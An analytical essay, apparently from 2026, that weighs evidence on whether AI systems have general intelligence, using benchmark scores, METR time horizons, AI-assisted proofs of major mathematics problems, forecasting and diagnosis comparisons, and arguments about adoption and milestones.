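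GDPval's tasks are tidier than office work. The brief contains or points to everything the machine needs, and there is only one round, so the machine can't ask what the client wants or respond to feedback. Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, hides the relevant documents among irrelevant files and half-finished projects. The best score on it in February was 30%, although experts need only about two hours per task. The clutter can't explain the whole difference from GDPval scores, because the designers of APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models.

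Because scores on GDPval were nearing the maximum, OpenAI built a harder successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the new test than GPT-6 Astra. This shows progress between models, but not how often either beats a professional.

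### How METR measures task length

METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve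 that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

GPT-5 makes a good example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two points are enough to reconstruct the curve. If t is the length of the task in minutes, then

odds of success = (137 / t)^0.815.

The odds of success are 1 to 1 (50%) on a 137-minute task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 25-minute task. The odds quadruple each time the task's length is divided by about five and a half.

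| Time a human expert needs | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 hours 30 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. GPT-5 sometimes failed short tasks and sometimes succeeded at long ones, so tasks had to be much shorter for its success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks could change them completely. But an employer who can't check every result may care more about the 99% horizon than about the 50% horizon reported in headlines.

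On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So its horizon of about two hours also doesn't mean that it had an even chance at every two-hour task.

### Running out of long tasks

Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 few were left. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the model with a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours.

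METR responded with a larger set of tasks, which it used for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. For the longest tasks, though, METR relies on estimates of how long people would need, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive. The human times used for comparison therefore become less reliable as the tasks get longer.

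The new set also includes tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse at these. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to train one to choose a promising research project, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

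Witkin criticizes the original measure more broadly in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that the sample of human professionals was small and biased, and that the tasks were unrealistic because they involved no cooperation or competition with others and rarely limited resources or penalized mistakes. These are fair objections to treating the horizon as a measure of ability at work in general. They matter less for comparisons between models, since every model is tested on the same tasks and measured against the same human times.

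The strongest evidence against a general horizon comes from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that models don't fail more often on projects that took freelancers longer. Models can't yet do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they need only a few minutes to finish some that take people hours. So a model with a one-week horizon can do a week's worth of certain kinds of programming, but it may still be unable to do an afternoon of a musician's work.

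### Using a computer as an office worker does

Desk jobs require the ability to use ordinary software. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports several tests of this ability. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests desktop computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Astra scored 41.4%, up from Sol's 18.1%. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional assignments with many steps.

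Newer models have passed some of these scores. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists AutomationBench scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost.

The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. If each task had ten steps and a machine always got seven of them right, it would score 70% without finishing any task. Similarly, an assistant who books the right flight on the wrong day has done most of the steps but failed at the task.

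### The same models inside companies

AI companies now publish some data on how well their models do the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of its agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

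A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. This treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and with only two points the result is rough. Still, it agrees with Naam's estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google.

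The horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is nearly 20 times as long as the two-hour horizon at OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how the two organisations measure human time. METR's professionals start with no knowledge of the project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant area could be up to ten times as fast. If so, a job that METR counts as 40 hours might take one of OpenAI's own engineers four. The rest of the gap is presumably because real work is messy. Naam gives larger gaps for 80% success, 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, but he compares real data with an extrapolation of METR's chart, and that extrapolation may be too high.

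Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a month later, none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee. These tests are closer to Nilsson's idea than most benchmarks because they measure whether the employer would accept the work, though one small institute does not represent the whole economy.

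A much broader study suggests that machines are improving at many kinds of work at once. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do, and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers. They found mostly steady improvement across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. We would expect this if the models are becoming more general, rather than if engineers were building a separate narrow system for each job. However, the study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could in principle help with.

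### Why adoption can lag behind ability

Employment figures may not immediately show that machines can do most jobs, because companies can be slow to use an able machine. Cost is one reason. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project. Only 15.8% of its results are acceptable, so a client who sent it every project at that price would spend about $950 for each acceptable one, and would also have to inspect all the failures. The average freelancer charged $600. If the success rate doubled, the machine would cost about $475 per acceptable result, making it cheaper than the freelancer. A modest improvement in ability can therefore lead to a sudden change in use after a long period of little apparent change.

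Other parts of a job can also cause delays. Suppose a software team spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code and the other 60 deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. A machine that writes code three times as fast cuts the 100 hours to 73, so the team can release about 36% more software. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could release only 67% more. Counting lines of code would therefore make the improvement look much larger than it is for customers waiting for new software.

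Managers also have to trust the system. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their caution seems reasonable when a mistake could cost far more than the work is worth.

In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, Ernest Davis points out that machines can also replace workers without having their abilities, because new technology often changes how people do a job. Email took work from postal workers without requiring a machine that could deliver letters. Employment in an occupation can therefore fall even if no machine can do its tasks.

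Job losses are poor evidence about general intelligence. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts in the United States to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small number, since US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. It is also hard to interpret. A company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway because of weak sales. And a company that stops hiring graduates because a model does their work makes no job cuts, so it wouldn't appear in the figures.

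### Why sales can run ahead of generality

Strong sales don't show that a machine is general either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer, and that revenue at the leading companies grew at historically fast rates. But a product can sell well because it does one common task cheaply, as pocket calculators did, or because its users supply the abilities it lacks.

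OpenAI's researchers are an example of the latter. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, even though agents failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. An expert who can quickly spot a bad result and try again can benefit greatly from a system that is right half the time, even though that system would be a poor replacement for the expert.

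The economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguishes machines that automate work from those that augment it by helping people do more. In an essay that quotes Nilsson's employment test, Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that a society that concentrates on automation may leave most people without economic power. Only automation counts towards the test, but AI sales figures include both, and most people now paying for AI still do their own jobs.

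### Coffee in an unfamiliar house

Two of the jobs on Nilsson's list, cleaner and roofer's helper, are mostly physical. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes how this became a well-known physical test for AGI, the coffee test. The robot has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee machine it may never have seen, work out how to use it, and find the coffee, water and a mug. Most adults can do this, but nobody can program the exact movements in advance because every household arranges its kitchen differently.

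Robots have improved a lot in 2026. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, Hindustan Times reports. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying the model can control physical robots even on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Its demonstrations include solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

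A production line is much more predictable than a stranger's kitchen, because the same kinds of part arrive in the same place all day. Small failure rates also add up. If making coffee takes 15 steps and a robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it will complete them all only 54% of the time, unless it can notice its mistakes and recover. Fable 5.2's results are more relevant to generality, because a model that nobody built for robotics can apparently apply what it knows to a robot's arms. But the robot was simulated, so the results don't show how the model would handle physical problems such as spills.

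People disagree about whether physical skill should count. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, while the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter has no such limit. Paralysis would have stopped Stephen Hawking from making coffee without making him less intelligent, so it would be wrong to fail a machine because its gripper is weak or its battery runs out. However, much of the coffee test's difficulty is mental, because the robot must understand what it sees, guess where people keep things and change its plan when a cupboard is empty.

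An examiner could separate the limits of a robot's hardware from those of its intelligence by letting a person operate the same robot by remote control, seeing only its camera feed. If the person can make coffee with it and the machine can't, the hardware is good enough and the machine lacks some ability to perceive, plan or control movement, which it seems fair to count against it. If the person also fails, the examiner learns little about the machine's intelligence.

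### What passing the employment test would prove

Machines could do most jobs without any of them being generally intelligent. In 1800 most people in the world worked on the land. Modern tractors, seed drills, combine harvesters and a few other machines can do most of the field work that those people did by hand. That work was a large part of all economically valuable work in 1800, but nobody thinks these machines are intelligent.

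Software could do the same for modern jobs. A thousand programs, each superb at one occupation and incapable of anything else, would together satisfy OpenAI's charter, which uses the plural "systems". But none of them could learn a new occupation, so engineers would have to build another program for it. The abilities need to belong to one system to count as evidence of general intelligence. The AGI Society makes this point about Astra. A more capable internal model at OpenAI produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Astra formalised and checked the proof, so the discovery isn't evidence of what Astra can do by itself.

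A machine could fail the employment test and still be generally intelligent, because people with general intelligence can fail it too. A hunter-gatherer who has never seen an office might be unable to do any of the jobs on Nilsson's list, and even a typical office worker couldn't do most of the 44 occupations in GDPval without years of training.

The hunter-gatherer and the office worker can, however, learn many of these jobs, so a better employment test would allow training. Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, which MIRI also describes, partly does this by requiring a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. But a current language model has already been trained on the textbooks, so it might pass most of the exams without learning anything from the classes.

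An examiner could avoid this by picking jobs that the system can't have studied, such as running the stockroom of a company with its own software and odd rules. The system would get what a new employee gets: manuals, colleagues to ask and a few weeks of practice. It would have to improve during those weeks, then do the same in a quite different job. Many ordinary people would pass this test several times in a working life, but a thousand narrow programs would fail at the first unfamiliar job.

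## Where the strongest systems succeed and fail

Machines had some of their greatest successes of 2026 on research problems rather than exam questions. The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Mathematicians have formulas that estimate how many primes there are up to any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the best of these formulas always stays close to the true count. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

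### How Alpöge and Claude shared the work

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day later. On 25 November some of Alpöge's colleagues, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both versions passed all his checks. Mathematicians still lack a complete account that a person can read. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide leaves thirteen steps without a written-out proof.

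Alpöge had prepared for this problem for years. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that in 2014 he told a Turkish television channel that solving it was his dream. He started from a simplified problem in which two quite different ideas worked well together, and steered Claude towards a part of number theory where the same combination might work. In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude was far ahead of him from then on.

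The note gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof is based on a method that solved a similar problem about functions. That method counts how many times over a function equals zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated the counting by linking many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Parts of the proof belong to a branch of number theory that Alpöge doesn't know well, and he published before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

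In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus says that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He thinks Alpöge's contribution shows that AGI has not arrived, because AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the work. An attempt from the summer gives him some support. Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and gave it little more than encouragement. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude coordinated about 60 subagents (copies of a model working on parts of the task) for a day and a half. Claude improved a known bound related to the hypothesis but didn't prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, it then offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

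The comparison is imperfect, though. Alpöge and Claude worked together for months rather than a day and a half, and their timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge may also have had a better model by then. His guidance probably mattered a great deal, but nobody knows how far Claude would have got without it.

Marcus's conclusion about AGI doesn't follow in any case. No person had proved the hypothesis alone in 167 years, and very few could have guided Claude to a proof. If needing help with this problem ruled out general intelligence, it would rule it out for people too. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). That seems fair as a division of credit, but it leaves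 open how well Claude would have done without the guidance.

### Proofs with less human guidance

The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on 6 November to which people contributed much less. It settles a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009.

The conjecture concerns formulas that take many yes-or-no inputs and give a number between 0 and 1. An input's influence measures how much the result changes, on average, when only that input flips. In a majority vote of 101 people who all vote at random, for example, each person's vote decides the outcome about 8% of the time. A formula's degree, d, is the largest number of inputs that it multiplies together. The conjecture is that if the result varies appreciably, at least one input has an influence that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/d as d grows. If this is true, an ordinary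 computer can keep reading the most influential input until it nearly knows the answer. Quantum computers then can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer would need, except perhaps on a small share of inputs.

The startup's research system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. It later improved the result twice. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean version. David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it. People had supplied the question and a good idea of the answer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says most experts already doubted the existence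 of the quantum speedups that the result rules out.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations falls between these two cases. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that under the equations the speed of some part of the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. In September an unreleased OpenAI model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, proved that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started.

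OpenAI's researchers made several important decisions. They had some groups of agents try to prove that blow-up can happen and others that it can't. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other famous problems to this one and showed them that solution. Later they collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

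The agents also built on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but their method needed a badly behaved outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the remaining hurdle was to make the force smooth, as the official problem requires.

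Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from work the two had done using its models. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before publication. But it said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If that data did help, the agents had a hint that other mathematicians lacked, though OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly.

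OpenAI's proof answers the official question, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Most mathematicians prefer to study the fluid without an outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on that harder version, written with AI help throughout. They had not yet released the numerical calculation their argument needs (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*), so their proof, unlike OpenAI's, could not be fully checked when it appeared.

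### One model or ten thousand agents

The number of agents behind a result varies enormously. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Result in 2026 | Agents | Time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound related to the Riemann hypothesis | About 60 | A day and a half | 31 million |
| Blow-up in a fluid without friction | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not published |
| Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion |

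If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a combined total of about a century. They wrote the equivalent of nearly a million books. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

Making many attempts can compensate for a low success rate if something can recognise a correct answer. If one attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, 10,000 separate attempts will almost certainly include at least one correct proof, and on average ten. Lean can pick those ten out from the 9,990 failures. In a field with no such checker, there would still be ten good answers, but nobody would know which they were. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, so they did more than make separate attempts. They could also test their work as they went, which a team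 writing a business plan can't do nearly as well.

A team of this size is more like a research community than one mathematician, so its success can't show that a single copy of the model is better than a single person. But copies of one model all start with the same skills, unlike a thousand narrow programs for a thousand jobs, so any copy could have produced each idea in the proof if given the right notes. Copies also share weaknesses, so if one misreads a diagram, the other 9,999 are likely to misread it too, and a vote among them won't help much.

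### Forecasts and diagnoses

Forecasting is useful for comparing people and machines because the answers don't exist when the forecasts are made, so no model can have seen them in training. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

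This again compares teams. Combining forecasts usually improves them, because some people guess too high and others too low. Bots that run on the same few models probably share more mistakes than people do, so they may gain less from being combined. AI systems also took the first two places in a separate contest in September, the Metaculus Cup, which they entered individually, so the tie doesn't depend only on combining forecasts.

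Claude did badly when asked to forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It admitted afterwards that it should have taken the question itself as a hint that something had happened. Human forecasts were also poor. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

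Microsoft compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated medical cases. Both started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

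The gap is large, but the human scores look low for ordinary work. Physicians who misdiagnosed more than half of their typical emergency patients would soon lose their jobs. They normally see and touch the patient and can ask a colleague, so the simulation probably handicapped them more than the machine. A generalist would also send many of the journal's cases to a specialist. The system had the equivalent of colleagues. In the version that Microsoft described in 2025, a language model played five doctors with different duties, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and raising objections. The results therefore show that a machine can outdo a generalist at working out a diagnosis from written answers, which is an important part of a doctor's job but not all of it.

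### Whether brilliance in mathematics is narrow

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. He points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib. Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that many people wrote over several years, and nothing like it exists for medicine or business.

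The comparison with Deep Blue is misleading in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude to write programs and summarise contracts. A system can be much better at one thing than at others without being narrow, just as a chess grandmaster can also cook and drive. Mathematics is also a broad field. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI. But a great proof is little evidence of what a model can do outside mathematics.

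Marcus's point about checking is much stronger, because a computer can mark a model's practice problems in mathematics as it can in programming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, makes almost the same point with alarm. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Both men think reliable checking explains the success, but they disagree about how much else can be checked as reliably as mathematics.

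The systems' success at forecasting and diagnosis shows that they can do more than mathematics, but not that Marcus is wrong about checking, because these problems also have definite answers. Every forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and the doctors' cases came with known diagnoses. A company can train models on old questions and cases, much as it does on solved equations. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan has no correct answer to check against, and the couple may not know what they want until they see it. The models METR tested did much worse on tasks that called for that kind of judgement.

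### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

The same models make mistakes that a child wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), published by Google researchers in November, tested 18 models for such mistakes with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

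The drop shows that the models don't always fail the same questions. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions and no others would score 97% however many times it was tested. If its mistakes fell at random instead, it would answer only 86% of questions correctly on all five tries, because 0.97⁵ is 0.86. The actual drop means that on roughly one question in nine, the best models can give the right answer, but not reliably. The variants matter because they show how well an ability holds up under small changes. For example, a child who can tell the time at ten past four but not at ten past five hasn't yet learned to read a clock.

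Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Their exam may make models look less reliable than most users will find them, because they built its questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. People make slips too, so 86% is below human level only if people given the same repeats score higher, which is very likely on questions this easy. Toby Walsh was confident that someone would find something trivial that defeats Astra, and he is probably right.

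### Competence and performance

An elementary mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, because people make such mistakes too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes between basketball players in a video. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game, even though they were able to recognise a gorilla.

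In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what someone knows or is able to do, from *performance*, what they actually do on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds a column wrongly has made an error of performance, while someone who never learned to add lacks the competence. An examiner can tell them apart by giving each of them more time, a sheet of paper and a second look, because only the accountant will then find the mistake.

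Kelly and colleagues' results include something close to this check. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with questions in text. Many of the text errors therefore look like slips, while the picture errors look more like a missing ability, because a model that misreads a picture is working from wrong information however long it reasons. This weakness is more serious than a person's susceptibility to illusions. People can check what they see with a ruler, and they seldom meet equal lines with misleading arrowheads outside psychology books. Poor vision affects a model whenever it has to read a chart, use unfamiliar software or find a mug in a cupboard.

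Good performance can also hide a lack of competence. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to the questioner's small, unintentional movements. Examiners should therefore make conditions easier when a machine fails and harder when it succeeds. The distinction between competence and performance is less useful to an employer, because a machine that can read an invoice but misreads one in ten still needs somebody to check its work.

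### Learning from experience after training

Companies normally stop changing the numbers inside a language model's network once training ends. The model can still learn within a task, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 show, but it keeps what it learns only in its input or in saved notes. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory reflects this.

One obstacle to letting a model's numbers keep changing is that new learning can erase old learning. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. While it learned the second set of sums it rapidly forgot the first, because the same numbers in the network stored both. A child, by contrast, doesn't forget how to count when learning the two-times table. Researchers call the problem catastrophic forgetting and have found ways to reduce it, such as mixing old examples with new ones,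 but doing that safely for every user of a huge model is much harder.

The Navier–Stokes effort shows how far a system can get without this kind of learning. Some agents solved an easier problem, and others then used the solution on the harder one. This is learning from experience in an ordinary sense, but the agents passed on what they had learned only as text. Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a better version of the model, but the training run that produced it had started before the effort did.

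Text works well for proofs, which are already text, but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as knowing which clients will complain or when an experiment is about to go wrong. Alpöge's sense of which approach to the Riemann hypothesis might work came from years of study, and he couldn't have written it down for Claude, so he had to guide Claude as it worked.

### How often people still steer

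AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind published the 88% figure, and Decrypt reported it in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

In this figure, a programmer who types one sentence of correction counts the same as one who rewrites half the code. It would be more informative to know how many changes would have been good enough without human help, and how long people spent on the rest. A new employee also works under direction, often for months, and nobody thinks this shows a lack of general intelligence. But a new employee usually needs less direction over time, because they remember earlier corrections. With a model whose weights are fixed, somebody has to write the corrections down and supply them again, or wait for the next version.

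## Deciding that a transition has happened

Machines that prove famous conjectures but misread pictures, or write most of a company's code but need people to steer them, are hard to classify as having or lacking general intelligence. Anyone judging them has to decide how much success is enough. That depends partly on whether the transition is an event with a date, a gradual change, or something not worth looking for.

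### A date or a slope

If the transition is an event, there was or will be a last day on which no machine has general intelligence. Brockman seems to think of it this way when he imagines people looking back and naming a model. Contracts and bets also need a date, and a date can be useful even if the change is gradual. For example, many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although people mature over years.

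If the change is gradual, any exact date is a convention of this kind. People with different thresholds will choose different dates, but perhaps not far apart. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would go from completing a working day's task to completing a working week's in about eight months.

The same progress can look sudden or gradual depending on the test. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a machine must get all of them right.

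| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

When a machine's success rate on each step of a long job rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on the whole job can rise from 8% to 61%, so the same improvement looks much larger if only finished jobs are scored. This may partly explain why ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" while Mertens and colleagues, who looked at thousands of ordinary work tasks, found mostly steady improvement. In ARC-AGI-3 a player must finish each level to reach the next, so a modest gain in understanding can raise the score a lot. A jump on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that machines have suddenly become general, and much better evidence would be a jump on many unrelated tests at once.

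### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They argue that no particular level of ability has special significance, and that a better model changes the economy only as companies build products around it, train their staff and reorganise.

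Narayanan's (2026) keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* gives the example of electricity in factories. Owners first tried putting electric generators where their steam boilers had been, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to learn to rearrange whole factories around the assembly line, with power wherever it was needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the ability to solve given tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A model that can work out which bills to pay has a capability, but it has power only if somebody gives it access to a bank account. They conclude that no level of capability would by itself put machines in control.

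They have a good case about the economy, but it doesn't settle whether computers have general intelligence. They say that people can identify AGI only in retrospect, because a system's impact depends on what everyone does with it after its release. That follows only if AGI means a machine that transforms the world. They also call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a machine outperforms people at their jobs. For instance, an AI can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. But a surgeon who moves to a country where her licence isn't valid hasn't lost her skill. In their own terms, she has lost power but kept her capability, and a test of general intelligence measures capability.

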